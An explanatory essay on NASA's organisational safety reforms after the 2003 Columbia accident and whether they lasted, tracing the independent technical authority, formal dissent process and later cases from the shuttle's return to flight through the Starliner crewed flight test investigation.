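# NASA's safety reforms after the Columbia accident, and whether they lasted

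## The Columbia accident, the board's demands and NASA's first reforms, 2003 to 2004

The space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, about 16 minutes before it was due to land, and its crew of seven died. NASA, the US civil space agency, had already lost one shuttle and its crew in January 1986, when Challenger came apart 73 seconds into its flight. The 13-member Columbia Accident Investigation Board, led by the retired admiral Hal Gehman, reported in August 2003 that NASA's organisation had as much to do with the accident as the piece of insulating foam that broke the wing. NASA then founded a centre for independent engineering analysis, replaced its outside safety advisers and began planning an engineering authority separate from the officials responsible for cost and schedule. Whether those changes lasted can be judged from the shuttle's last years, Boeing's Starliner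 capsule and the Artemis programme to return to the Moon.

### The foam strike and the missing pictures

A shuttle orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew, rode into space on the side of a large foam-covered fuel tank. During Columbia's launch on 16 January, a block of foam came off the tank near the bipod, the struts that held the orbiter's nose, and punched a hole in the left wing. The hole did no harm in orbit, but on the way down hot gas entered through it and the orbiter tore apart. In *Steven Wallace, Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, a 20th-anniversary interview in Aerospace America, Wallace recalled that the board's test shots at the heat-resistant panels of the wing's leading edge made a hole you could put your head through.

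Engineers saw the strike on launch film the next day but could not tell exactly where it had landed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) describes three separate requests for military pictures of the wing. The first came from the film analysts on the flight's second day, the second from a manager at the shuttle's main contractor, and the third from Rodney Rocha, an engineer who co-chaired the team assessing the damage. By 22 January two shuttle managers had approached the Defense Department. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team in charge of the flight, then asked several colleagues whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and none did. She did not ask the damage team, which wanted the pictures. NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it.

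According to notes that the board obtained, Ham said nothing could be done about damage even if pictures revealed it. NASA's engineers checked this at the board's request and found that Columbia's crew could have stretched their supplies to 15 February, and that round-the-clock work could have had the shuttle Atlantis ready to fetch them by 10 February. The board judged a rescue challenging but feasible if managers had learned of the damage before the seventh day of the flight. The cancellation came on the seventh day, which was already too late, but the film analysts had made their request five days earlier, in time for a rescue. A repair by spacewalk was less promising, and NASA rated it high risk.

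### How foam became acceptable

NASA's design rules forbade the tank to shed any debris, yet debris hit the shuttle on every flight. Foam from the left side of the bipod came off on at least seven of 113 missions, or about one in ten of the missions with usable pictures. After the first known case, in 1983, NASA opened an "in-flight anomaly", which meant a named office had to solve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers closed it once technicians had repaired the orbiter's tiles, and the paperwork mentioned no fix for the shedding. By 1992 one office was calling foam damage an "accepted risk" and another "not a safety-of-flight issue". Over time managers used the two terms almost interchangeably, although only the first meant the foam was a threat.

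In October 2002, three months before Columbia flew, a piece of bipod foam measuring 4 by 5 by 12 inches came off and gouged a booster. This time managers declined to classify the foam loss as an anomaly, the decision that mattered most. They instead asked the tank's project office to find the cause, and let the deadline slip until after the next two missions, the second of which was Columbia's.

The foam came up at the next flight readiness review, the meeting before a launch where responsible officials state whether they are "go" or "no-go". The tank's project manager argued that the design had not changed, that experienced workers applied the foam and that no earlier loss had endangered an orbiter. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the claim about the design was false and that the other two points gave no reason to expect the foam to stay on. NASA's headquarters safety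 office cited a 99 percent probability that the foam would stay on, based on a calculation that left out several known losses. The officials signed off on the launch. The foam was not discussed at Columbia's own review, because the rules required discussion only of formal anomalies. While Columbia was in orbit, Ham reread the project manager's argument and wrote to her superior that it "was lousy then and still is".

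The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this pattern the normalization of deviance. People come to accept events that are not supposed to happen because nothing terrible has followed yet. Each safe landing looked like evidence that foam was harmless, though it showed only that the foam had not yet hit a vital spot hard enough. Each formal acceptance also made the next objection harder to raise. Anyone who called the strike on Columbia dangerous had to contradict a consensus from the shuttle's most rigorous review, in which many of the same people had taken part. The warning looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time, and the board conceded that foam was a weak signal compared with the engines and boosters, where managers expected trouble. But that concession does not excuse the October decision, when managers had a fresh case of damage and no explanation for it.

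Foam was one of many risks that the shuttle programme tolerated. When the programme could not redesign or replace a critical part, it granted a waiver, which is formal permission to fly without meeting a requirement. In its *Report Volume I* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted 4,222 items in the most critical class, where a failure could destroy the orbiter and kill the crew. Of these, 3,233 had waivers, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

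### Who had to prove what

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's other central finding was that engineers in effect had to prove the shuttle unsafe, when a sound safety rule would have made managers prove it safe. "NASA inverted this burden of proof", the board wrote. Managers would seek pictures only if the damage team could show a "mandatory" need for them. To show that need, the team had to establish that the strike threatened the flight, which it could not do without the pictures. Its computer model was no substitute, since the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was built to handle. The commission on the Challenger accident had made the same finding in 1986 about the night before that launch, when NASA wanted a contractor to prove that it was not safe to fly.

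NASA had safety staff whose job was to break such a circle, but they said little in meetings. When a colleague raised the question of getting pictures of Columbia, the agency's most senior safety official deferred to the shuttle managers. The board blamed NASA's organisational structure more than the character of the individuals. The Space Shuttle Program, the NASA organisation that ran the vehicle, controlled schedule, cost, safety, technical requirements and waivers. It also bought its safety services from NASA's field centres, so it funded the people who checked its work. One division chief at the Johnson Space Center in Houston held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters, and was expected to assess his own work independently.

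NASA already knew about these problems. After the Challenger accident, the investigating commission had asked for a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and the programmes continued to fund the safety staff at the field centres. Government auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990, as did a NASA review team in 1999.

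### The board's demands

Four of the board's 29 recommendations deal with this structure:

- Recommendation 7.5-1 called for an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body able to grant waivers to them. It would also decide what counts as an anomaly, run the hazard analyses and verify launch readiness for itself. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.
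- Recommendation 7.5-2 would give the headquarters safety office direct command of the whole shuttle safety organisation, with its own money.
- Recommendation 7.5-3 asked NASA to rebuild the office that was meant to integrate the parts of the shuttle, so that it covered the orbiter too.
- Recommendation 9.1-1 required a detailed plan for all three changes, and yearly reports to Congress on progress.

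The first of these addresses both findings. If someone outside the programme decides what is an anomaly, a manager with a launch date to meet can no longer reclassify falling foam as routine. The same person would also have to approve every exception, so the programme would have to justify flying.

The board made 15 of its 29 recommendations conditions for the next launch. Most of the 15 concern hardware, cameras and inspection. Of the four recommendations above, only 9.1-1 is on the list, so NASA had to produce a plan for an independent authority before it flew again, but did not have to have one working. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board explained in *A Look Ahead* (2003) that changing NASA's organisation and culture would take longer than the shuttle could reasonably be grounded. The board also saw a danger in waiting, because the energy that follows an accident "will inevitably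 dissipate over time", and it expected resistance inside NASA. It did not say who would check on the slower reforms, only that enforcement had to rest with the White House and Congress. An outside Return to Flight Task Group would judge only the conditions for launch.

### Doubts, and a new safety panel

NASA's Administrator, Sean O'Keefe, repeatedly told congressional hearings in September 2003, "We get it." *After the Tragedy* (Cowen, 2003) reported that month that several space historians and scientists, including former NASA employees, disagreed. NASA's first plan aimed to resume flights as early as March 2004, which Alex Roland, a historian at Duke University, saw as a rush back to business as usual. The critics were judging NASA's intentions only weeks after the board had reported, but the aftermath of Challenger supported their doubts.

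NASA first replaced its outside safety advisers. Congress had created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (the safety panel) in 1968, after a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule killed three astronauts on the ground. The panel's record before Columbia was mixed at best. In 1996 it found no unacceptable new risk in the contract that handed much of the shuttle's daily operation to a private company, but the board said that finding had not lasted. Flight International reported that the panel's members resigned after the board called the panel ineffective. NASA appointed nine new members from the armed forces, civil aviation, industry and universities, none of them current or former NASA employees, and the new panel could set its own agenda.

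Congress strengthened the panel by requiring it to report every year to NASA and to Congress. According to NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP)*, the report must cover compliance with the board's recommendations, as well as management and safety culture. This partly settled who would monitor the slower reforms, though the panel can still only review and advise.

### The NASA Engineering and Safety Center

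O'Keefe founded the NASA Engineering and Safety Center (NESC) in 2003 to make independent tests and analyses of the agency's hardest technical problems. Columbia had exposed the need for it, because the team assessing the shuttle's damage had lacked the means and the standing to settle a question that programme managers did not want to pursue. Headquarters funds the NESC through the Office of the Chief Engineer, so programmes do not pay for reviews of their own work. Anyone at NASA may ask for an assessment. The NESC then assembles a small team for that problem, drawing specialists from across NASA and, where necessary, from industry and universities. Its reports include a section for alternative viewpoints, where team members who disagree can explain why.

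The first assessment, in November 2003, examined CALIPSO, a satellite due for launch in early 2006, rather than the shuttle. CALIPSO used mechanical fittings to contain its highly toxic propellant, instead of the welded joints NASA normally used. The team drew up a fault tree, a diagram of everything that could make a fitting leak, and checked whether the builders had guarded against each cause. NASA and the satellite's managers used the result to decide whether the mission was safe to fly.

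In NASA's *A Look Back*, five founding members of the NESC reviewed the centre's first 15 years and more than 850 assessments. A little over half of those in the first four years concerned the shuttle and the space station. The founders recalled that programmes were reluctant to lend their best people, and that shuttle managers doubted an outsider could learn the vehicle fast enough to be useful. They also recalled that the NESC sometimes disagreed with a programme about launch readiness. It could then take its view to the Chief Engineer and ultimately to the Administrator, but it could not stop the launch. "It's not that the NESC has the final say", said Michael Gilbert, one of the five; its job is to make sure that those who decide know the risk. This is the centre's own account, and the number of assessments does not show how often a programme changed course because of one.

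Ralph Roe was a curious choice for first director. He had run the shuttle's vehicle engineering office during Columbia's last flight, and mission staff had recorded him as one of three managers who saw no need for military pictures of the shuttle. The appointment did not go against the advice of the board, which had warned against expecting new people to fix NASA's problems, but it put one of the old managers in charge of a new check on such managers.

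### The Diaz Team

The board had investigated the shuttle, but much of what it found could have been true of any NASA project. O'Keefe asked Al Diaz, director of the Goddard Space Flight Center, to work out how much. The Diaz Team, which included three other centre directors and two headquarters executives, reviewed each of the board's 193 recommendations, observations and findings and circulated a draft to staff for comment. On 30 January 2004 it reported that 85 applied to the whole agency. In the chapter *Organizational Structure*, the team listed 13 that concerned lines of authority and accepted that NASA's safety and engineering organisations lacked authority and independence.

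The team derived 40 actions and seven broader goals from the 85 items. These were meant to produce working checks and balances, open communication without fear of retribution, and better management of risk. The team left the detailed planning to the headquarters offices that would do the work, hoping they would feel the changes were their own.

The implementation plan that NASA (2004) issued on 30 March divided the 40 actions among seven headquarters offices and gave them 45 days to write detailed plans. The offices' progress would be recorded in a database and reviewed by the Deputy Administrator at least every two months. NASA made no one responsible for the seven goals because it expected the actions to achieve them. Many of the actions were modest. Several were instructions to "review current policies" on some subject, which an office could do without changing anything. The Diaz Team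 itself, made up entirely of senior NASA officials, was to carry out the independent assessment, beginning in July 2004. The plan is therefore good evidence of NASA's intentions, but not of whether it finished the work. The board's most important demand, the independent technical authority, was action 9, assigned to the Office of Safety and Mission Assurance.

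## Technical authority and the shuttle's return to flight, 2004 to 2011

In NASA's first version of the independent technical authority, the Administrator delegated authority over technical requirements to the Chief Engineer, who passed it on to named experts through "technical warrants". Some warrant holders were responsible for a whole vehicle, such as the shuttle, and others for a discipline, such as structures. Only the warrant holder could grant a waiver, and no programme controlled that person's job or funding. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023), a training presentation, traces the idea to the board's admiration for the US Navy's submarine safety programme.

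The new safety panel was supportive but unsure. According to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *First Quarterly Report for 2004* (2004), its chair, retired vice admiral Joseph Dyer, did not yet understand how technical competence would extend across NASA. Members agreed that the NASA Engineering and Safety Center (NESC) could support a technical authority but not serve as one. They also worried about who would monitor the slower reforms after the Return to Flight Task Group disbanded, because the job was too big for eight people meeting every quarter.

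### Twelve conditions out of fifteen

The Task Group delivered its verdict in June 2005, a month before the shuttle flew again. The Return to Flight Task Group's *Executive Summary* (2005) found that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the board's 15 conditions. The three it missed were the ones that bore most directly on the accident:

- **Stopping debris at the source.** NASA removed the bipod foam that had doomed Columbia and added heaters against ice, but the tank could still shed pieces big enough to cripple an orbiter. The engineers working on the tank had met the debris limits NASA gave them. Those limits later proved too loose for what the orbiter could withstand.
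- **Hardening the orbiter.** NASA dropped its long-term plan after President George W. Bush decided in 2004 to retire the shuttle by 2010.
- **Repairing damage in orbit.** By a slim margin, the members judged the repair methods too immature to rely on in an emergency.

The last resort was to shelter the crew of a damaged shuttle in the International Space Station until a second shuttle could fetch them. The Task Group thought the plan workable, but expected that using it would end the shuttle programme and perhaps the station programme.

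The board had asked only for a plan for organisational change before the next launch, and NASA had one. The Task Group also reviewed the changes themselves and gave a mixed assessment. The warrant system matched what the board wanted, but people inside NASA still resisted it. NASA had openly refused to put the field centres' safety offices under headquarters' direct command, and the Task Group sympathised with the refusal.

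The Task Group had no mandate to judge whether the shuttle was safe to launch. But one of its two chairs, the former astronaut Richard Covey, gave his personal view that NASA was accepting risk "in an appropriate manner" (Kestenbaum, 2005, *Report Questions Some NASA Procedures*).

### The annex by seven members

Seven of the Task Group's 25 members thought the score of 12 out of 15 gave too favorable an impression. One was Colonel Susan Helms, a former astronaut who later chaired the safety panel, and another was Rosemary O'Leary, who already sat on it. In *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005) praised the workforce but wrote that the effort as a whole "was not effectively led or managed".

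Their main complaint was about launch dates. They listed 15 successive dates for the first flight, none more than a year away when NASA set it. Engineers therefore kept choosing whatever they could finish in time. NASA went ahead with the inspection boom, for example, before anyone knew how small a crack it needed to detect. Several engineers told the group they would have chosen differently if they had known the shuttle would stay grounded for two years.

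The annex also describes ways around the new checks. NASA had faced criticism for having too many waivers, so the tank project put its unfinished certification work into a "Verification Limitations Document", which it said would make waivers unnecessary. At a review in February 2005 a senior manager said that items did not have to be certified to fly, and nobody objected. Ralph Roe, the NESC's director, formally asked for a pause to evaluate the new computer models of debris. He received no answer, although the NESC and others later carried out limited reviews, which suggests that the centre had little influence even though Roe was willing to act independently.

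The seven found that NASA was urging everyone to speak up, but that rank and force of personality still often settled disagreements. "More people were talking, but not many more were listening", they wrote. They had also heard managers justify a risk of ice damage because earlier flights had returned without serious harm, the same argument NASA had made about foam before the accident.

The minority who made these observations chose their own examples and did not present the observations as conclusions. But Michael Griffin, who became Administrator in April 2005, later conceded their central point. In a November 2008 memo, which the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (2009) published with its annual report, Griffin wrote that NASA had always been "X months from flight", and that X was too small for anyone to work out what needed doing. Griffin himself had added the final delay of three months,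 to fit a heater that the tank project had earlier left off.

### Foam again on STS-114

Discovery launched on mission STS-114 on 26 July 2005. About two minutes into the flight, a piece of foam weighing nearly a pound came off the external tank's PAL ramp, a long ridge of foam that shielded pipes and cables from the airflow. The foam missed the orbiter, but NASA suspended further launches the next day.

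Much of what NASA had built since Columbia worked. New cameras caught the foam loss, and the crew inspected the wings with the boom. Astronauts on the station photographed Discovery's belly as it turned over below them. Unlike on Columbia's last flight, nobody had to prove a "mandatory" need for pictures. The station crew's photographs showed two strips of filler sticking out between the tiles, and a spacewalker pulled them out.

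The failure had occurred earlier. According to Griffin's memo, the investigation found that workers had substantially reworked the PAL ramp's foam, that opinions had differed on whether it was fit to fly, and that nobody had discussed these doubts with senior management. NASA had by then spent two and a half years trying to bring out such doubts, and this was the part of the shuttle that everyone was watching. It is the clearest evidence from this period that the early reforms had not reached the working level. The seven members had finished their annex before the launch, so hindsight about the foam did not shape their criticism.

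### STS-121: two no-go votes

NASA removed the PAL ramps before the next flight, STS-121. It kept the ice/frost ramps, which were smaller blocks of foam over the brackets that held the tank's pipes. Engineers wanted to redesign these too, but shuttle managers preferred to test one large change to the tank's shape at a time.

At the flight readiness review in June 2006, Chief Engineer Christopher Scolese and the safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, were both no-go for launching STS-121. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reported further objections from the Johnson, Kennedy and Marshall centres. Engineers at Marshall, the centre responsible for the tank, predicted that foam would break off the ice/frost ramps four times on this flight. The formal assessment rated the risk "probable/catastrophic", the worst rating on NASA's chart.

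Griffin decided to launch. He argued that foam damage could destroy an orbiter without killing its crew. The danger came during reentry, as it had with Columbia, so a crew that found the damage in orbit could stay on the station and wait for rescue. He also feared that a long wait for new ramps would crowd the remaining flights into the last months before retirement and create the kind of schedule pressure that had preceded Columbia.

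The two dissenters accepted the first part of this. A Space.com report, *STS-121 Launch Dissent Stemmed From Risk to Shuttle, Not Astronauts*, quoted Scolese as saying that the risk "was to the vehicle and not the crew". The dispute was therefore narrower than the votes suggest, since all three men thought the astronauts could get home and disagreed about whether to risk losing an orbiter.

The safe haven made a death less likely, but it depended on several things going right. The crew would have to find the damage, and the Task Group had warned that the new cameras could not guarantee that. The station would have to support the extra people for weeks. NASA would then have to launch a rescue shuttle soon after foam had crippled the first, and the rescue shuttle would face the same hazard because its tank had the same foam and ramps.

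Discovery launched on 4 July 2006, and Griffin later wrote that the tank performed well, but one successful flight could not show that the dissenters had misjudged the risk.

NASA did hear dissent over STS-121. In 2003, engineers' worries had stalled among middle managers. In 2006, the two most senior technical officials put their objections on the record, and the Administrator answered them. Harwood (2006), in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*, recorded both men explaining their positions to the press within days. Their objections did not change the decision. The board had wanted an authority that verified launch readiness for itself, but the Administrator could overrule both officials.

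### Griffin's second design

Griffin was meanwhile replacing the warrant system. His design gave NASA two chains of command, one through the programmes and the other through the field centres, which employ most of the engineers. Both ended at the Associate Administrator, NASA's equivalent of a chief operating officer. Technical authority now ran through the centres. According to NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer*, it passes from the Administrator through the Associate Administrator to three headquarters officials: the Chief Engineer, the safety chief and the chief medical officer. They delegate it to the centre directors, who delegate it to selected people below them. Safety and health thus gained their own technical authorities alongside engineering.

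A project that wanted a waiver from an engineering requirement applied to its chief engineer, who belonged to the centre's engineering organisation. Requests to waive a higher-level requirement went to the technical authority at that level.

In his memo, Griffin presented the change as a return to the way NASA had run Apollo. Scolese gave a more practical reason in a companion memo, writing that technical staff had no way to take a concern up the chain without repercussions when Griffin's team arrived, and that a second chain of command provided one. The new model also suited the centres better. According to the NASA training presentation, it was closer to what the Goddard Space Flight Center already did. It covered every spaceflight programme, whereas the board had been concerned with the shuttle.

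Griffin's design arguably weakened the independence the board had asked for, because technical authority passes through centre directors, who need programme work to keep their staff employed, and through an Associate Administrator who also answers for the programmes. NASA replies that engineering and safety still have their own funding and reporting lines, so a programme manager cannot punish an engineer for saying no. That is true, and it addresses the worst problem with the old arrangement, but it does not protect engineers from pressure on a whole centre or on NASA as a whole.

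The design also allowed some engineers to hold programme duties and technical authority at once. NASA's *Technical Authority Process* addressed this with the principle that nobody "can grade his or her own work". An engineer with both roles could not have the deciding voice on a board that waived requirements at their own level unless a second technical authority without programme duties was involved.

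### How a formal dissent travels

NASA wrote a path for disagreements into its 2007 rules for spaceflight programmes. It first called the result a "dissenting opinion" and later a "formal dissent". Anyone on a team may use it, whether the subject is safety, engineering or money. A person who disagrees with a decision can still choose to support it, and the formal path begins only when that person asks for a higher-level review. It then runs as follows:

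1. The two sides write a joint account of the dispute, with the facts they agree on, each side's position and reasons, and what each recommends. If time is short they can present it aloud and write it up afterwards.
2. The account goes to the next level of management in the chains involved, and the level above that receives notice of it.
3. Managers at that next level decide. They record the decision, send it to the dissenter and file it with the programme's records.
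4. A dissenter who is still unhappy can appeal, one level at a time, as far as the Administrator.

A risk to human life needs more approvals than other risks. The technical authorities must agree that the risk is acceptable, and the people who will take it, or an official who speaks for them, must consent. The programme manager must then formally accept it. If a technical authority refuses, the manager cannot proceed without taking the disagreement to higher management.

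The written account is the most important part of this process. Together with the notice to a second level of management, it makes it harder for a manager to quietly drop a concern, as happened with the request for pictures of Columbia's wing. But the process starts only if someone is willing to dissent by name, and the final appeal goes to the Administrator, who is also responsible for the whole agency's schedule.

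### STS-119: a valve and a delay

The next serious test came in November 2008, when a flow control valve on Endeavour let through too much hydrogen gas during launch. Each of the shuttle's three main engines sent some hydrogen gas back to the tank through one of these valves to keep the tank at the right pressure. After the landing, technicians found that a small piece had broken off the valve's moving part. Endeavour was not damaged, but a fragment travelling at high speed could in principle puncture the pipe downstream, causing hydrogen to leak near the engines.

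The next flight, Discovery's STS-119 mission, was due to launch on 12 February 2009. Engineers could not yet say why the piece had broken, how likely another break was or what size of fragment a pipe could survive. NASA postponed the launch several times while teams fired fragments at sample pipes and modelled the flow. On 20 February a flight readiness review lasted more than 12 hours and ended without approval, because engineering and safety officials were not satisfied that the evidence supported a launch. NASA dropped the planned launch date and did not immediately set another.

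Over the next two weeks, engineers adapted an electromagnetic technique that could find tiny valve cracks that had been hard to find in earlier inspections. NASA fitted Discovery with valves that had passed the new check. It approved the flight at a further review on 6 March, and Discovery launched on 15 March, four days after an unrelated hydrogen leak had stopped an attempt.

In this case, doubts raised during the review changed the decision without an appeal to the Administrator. Managers also had to show that the shuttle was safe to fly, as the board had wanted. After the foam strike of October 2002, they had taken the shuttle's safe return as a reason to keep flying. This time, although Endeavour had returned safely, they treated its broken valve as a problem that they had to explain before the next launch.

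The doubters in 2009 had two advantages over those in the earlier case. A burst hydrogen line would threaten the crew during the climb to orbit, when they could not shelter in the space station, so nobody could separate the risk to the crew from the risk to the vehicle. The doubters could also name tests that would settle the question within weeks, whereas new ice/frost ramps would have taken months. STS-119 shows that technical dissent could delay a flight by about a month, but not that it could have won a much longer delay at greater cost.

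### The safety panel's verdicts

The safety panel grew steadily more positive about these changes. In 2006 it accepted Griffin's design but worried about how long it would take to put in place. A year later the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (2008) reported that headquarters understood technical authority well, but that understanding varied between centres. Staff at the Glenn Research Center in Ohio understood the new system's purpose and were implementing it. At the Dryden Flight Research Center in California the panel found no opposition, but people were unsure what they were supposed to do. The panel judged progress too slow and feared that a change of leadership could halt it. It was more pleased with shuttle meetings, which it found "open and vigorous", with dissenting views welcome.

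The panel was even more positive in its report on 2008. It was "impressed" by the emphasis on technical authority and dissent, but said safety work was not yet part of every stage of a programme. In a memo in the same volume, Griffin complained of "excess process" and wrote that too many people with a minor stake in a decision believed their voice was essential to it. He had a point about slow decisions, but it would have been hard to write a rule for telling minor voices from important ones, because the engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing had also seemed minor.

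The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (2010) found that in 2009 NASA spoke more plainly about risk inside the agency and did better at making sure dissenters were heard. It also praised the preparations for that year's repair of the Hubble Space Telescope. A shuttle in Hubble's orbit could not reach the space station, so NASA kept a second shuttle ready to launch as a rescue ship.

The panel based its judgments mainly on briefings, visits and meetings, which show more about what NASA's leaders intended than about what a junior engineer would dare to say. It also had trouble getting answers from NASA, which by the end of 2009 had replied to only three of the 25 recommendations the panel made that year.

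The three conditions that NASA had not met in 2005 were still open in 2008, when the panel concluded that only a major redesign could fully meet them. They concerned the hazard that had destroyed Columbia, and the panel asked NASA to decide formally whether to accept the remaining risk, as the new system was meant to require. NASA closed all three in 2009, but the panel could not tell whether any manager had formally recorded accepting the risk.

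The shuttle flew 22 missions after the Columbia accident without losing a crew, the last in July 2011. That record is a weak test of the reforms, because the shuttle had also landed safely 87 times in a row between the Challenger and Columbia accidents.

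## The Starliner crewed flight test and its investigation, 2014 to 2026

After the shuttle retired, NASA had no spacecraft that could take astronauts to the International Space Station. It bought seats from Russia for as much as $90 million each while its Commercial Crew Program sought a replacement from American companies. In 2014 NASA awarded fixed-price contracts of $4.2 billion to Boeing, for a capsule called Starliner, and $2.6 billion to SpaceX, for Crew Dragon. According to *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026), NASA wanted two different vehicles so that one could fly if the other was late or grounded.

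The companies own their spacecraft, and NASA buys rides. A company that overspends must cover the difference, and GeekWire reported in August 2024 that Boeing had already absorbed about $1.6 billion. NASA also limited its own role, relying mostly on insight (watching a contractor's work) and less on oversight (directing or approving it). A technical authority, one of the checks NASA created after Columbia, can refuse an exception to a requirement only if it knows that the vehicle falls short. On Starliner, that depended partly on what Boeing's contract let NASA see.

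SpaceX did well under the same form of contract. NASA certified its Crew Dragon in 2020, and the spacecraft had flown 12 operational crews by June 2026, so the form of contract cannot by itself explain Starliner's troubles. *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, an audit that NASA's inspector general published that month, offers part of the explanation. It found that NASA was overconfident in Boeing because the company had long experience in space and was using components that had flown before, and that NASA therefore accepted launch schedules Boeing could not meet.

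### Two uncrewed tests and an accepted risk

Starliner first flew in 2019, without a crew. A coding error set its clock wrongly, so the capsule fired its thrusters at the wrong time and used so much fuel that it could not reach the station. NASA labelled the flight a "high visibility close call", a category for events that injured nobody but could have become a serious mishap. A joint review team gave Boeing 61 corrective actions, all about software, and NASA promised to watch Boeing's programming more closely.

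The thrusters received less attention. Some had failed on the 2019 flight, and earlier ground tests had suggested that they could get hotter than Boeing had qualified them for. Stuck valves delayed a second test flight from 2021 to 2022. Starliner reached the station on that flight, but three thrusters in its service module, the section behind the crew cabin, failed on the way. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's Administrator in December 2025, said that the investigations of these flights often "stopped short of the proximate or the direct cause". He added that some of the diagnoses were wrong, Aerospace America reported.

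NASA nevertheless accepted the thruster risk for the first flight with astronauts. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, NASA's investigators later concluded that the agency had done so without resolving the heating problem and had mischaracterised its severity. The decision closely resembles the handling of the shuttle's foam, in that a fault had recurred, the vehicle had come home each time, and managers approved the next flight without knowing the cause.

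They also had little time to find it, because the programme spent 41 of the 60 months before the crewed test within six months of a planned launch date. Griffin had criticised the same habit in 2008. The inspector general found that NASA had not used even its limited right to see Boeing's flight simulator training data, so it never fully analysed failures in the simulations. NASA's rules also required the propulsion system to be able to perform the burn that brings the capsule out of orbit even after two failures. SpaceQ (2026) reports that Starliner's system could not do this, a flaw that dated from early in the design but came to light only shortly before launch.

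### Five thrusters on the approach

Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams lifted off on 5 June 2024 for a mission of eight to 14 days. Helium, which pressurises the propulsion system, leaked on the way up. The next day, as Starliner approached the station, its software stopped using five of the 28 small thrusters in the service module. The thrusters had not broken, but the pressure in their combustion chambers had gone outside set limits.

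A spacecraft needs control in six degrees of freedom to dock: movement along three axes and rotation about each. Starliner lost the ability to move forward towards the station, and its pitch and yaw control were degraded. Wilmore took manual control while controllers on the ground worked to restart the five failed thrusters. They recovered four, and Starliner docked. The investigators praised the decision to continue docking, because backing away or heading straight home might have made the thruster problem worse.

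Heat probably caused the thruster problems. It turned some of the oxidiser to vapour before it reached the combustion chambers, and it made the Teflon seals on the valves' moving parts swell into the path of the remaining oxidiser. Emily B (2026), in *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*, adds that the valves were badly designed and made, and did not hold the seals fully in place. Engineers knew much less in the summer of 2024, when PBS reported that they had seen seals swell in ground tests and then return to their normal size, and could not explain why. This mattered for the crew's return because the same thrusters had to keep the capsule pointing the right way while larger engines slowed it for reentry.

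### A summer of argument

Officials from Boeing and the Commercial Crew Program indicated throughout the summer that they expected Wilmore and Williams to come home on Starliner. Steve Stich, the NASA programme's manager, told reporters that this was the plan. Other parts of NASA disagreed. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* (Clark, 2025) reported that many staff came to believe their only task was to find a way to approve the return.

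Charlie Precourt, a former shuttle commander on the safety panel, later described two ways NASA could have framed the problem. It could work towards proving Starliner safe for the crew, or it could declare Starliner no-go and plan around another vehicle unless engineers learned how to keep the failures from recurring. Both approaches required evidence of safety, but while that evidence was inconclusive, the first kept Starliner as the ride home as engineers searched for grounds to approve it, and the second had the crew already assigned a different ride. Precourt thought the second was right for Starliner, but said many people involved believed NASA had chosen the first.

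NASA announced on 24 August that it would bring the capsule back empty. It said it had made the decision because the uncertainty and "lack of expert concurrence" did not meet its requirements for human spaceflight. Scientific American reported that, according to Ken Bowersox, the head of space operations, all of the roughly one dozen NASA offices polled had favoured an empty return.

Starliner landed in New Mexico in early September. During the descent, one of the crew cabin's own thrusters failed, leaving a single thruster to control one axis. The investigators wrote that losing the remaining thruster would have killed a crew. Corrosion was the leading explanation, so this was a different fault from the one engineers had argued about all summer. Wilmore and Williams returned on a Crew Dragon on 18 March 2025, 286 days after launch.

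### The Program Investigation Team's report

NASA chartered the Program Investigation Team in February 2025, five months after the capsule landed. The team finished in November, and Isaacman released its report of more than 300 pages on 19 February 2026, with many technical details blacked out. The team based its findings on the organisation on 66 interviews with people ranging from senior managers to line engineers. It made 61 recommendations to NASA, according to Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026). These are separate from the 61 software actions of 2020.

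The report gives three root causes:

- NASA's hands-off approach to the contract left it with too little knowledge of the spacecraft. In the report's words, which Behind the Black quotes, NASA was "accepting a development vehicle as a service".
- Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate, and the company relied on subcontractors without supervising them enough. As a result the thrusters ran outside the range for which they had qualified.
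- The Commercial Crew Program wanted two successful providers so much that it accepted greater risk to get them.

The third is the most uncomfortable for NASA, because having two providers was itself a safety measure, meant to preserve access to the station if one vehicle was grounded. Isaacman wrote in a letter to staff that witnesses routinely described a belief that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched.

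The report's account of dissent, which Roberto (2026) quotes at length in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, is the part most relevant to the reforms of 2003 to 2007. The station programme, the flight operations staff and the technical authorities all felt that managers undervalued or ignored their views. It took what the report calls "governance intervention" to get more data analysed before the final decision. People thought that the programme's leaders had made up their minds early, and some stopped objecting. One interviewee summed up the mood as "Why bother?" Some staff also felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, instead of Boeing having to show it was safe. Columbia's engineers made the same complaint about the burden of proof in 2003.

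The mission management team published no agenda for its meetings, so people attended every one in case it decided how the crew would return. Interviewees recalled shouting, and Roulette, reporting for Reuters, quoted one who said there "wasn't a clear path for conflict resolution between the teams". NASA had had a written process for formal dissent since 2007, but it was for disputes within NASA's own chains of command. It may have been poorly suited to a mission that the Commercial Crew Program, the station programme and Boeing ran together, with overlapping roles. People may also have known of the process and preferred not to use it.

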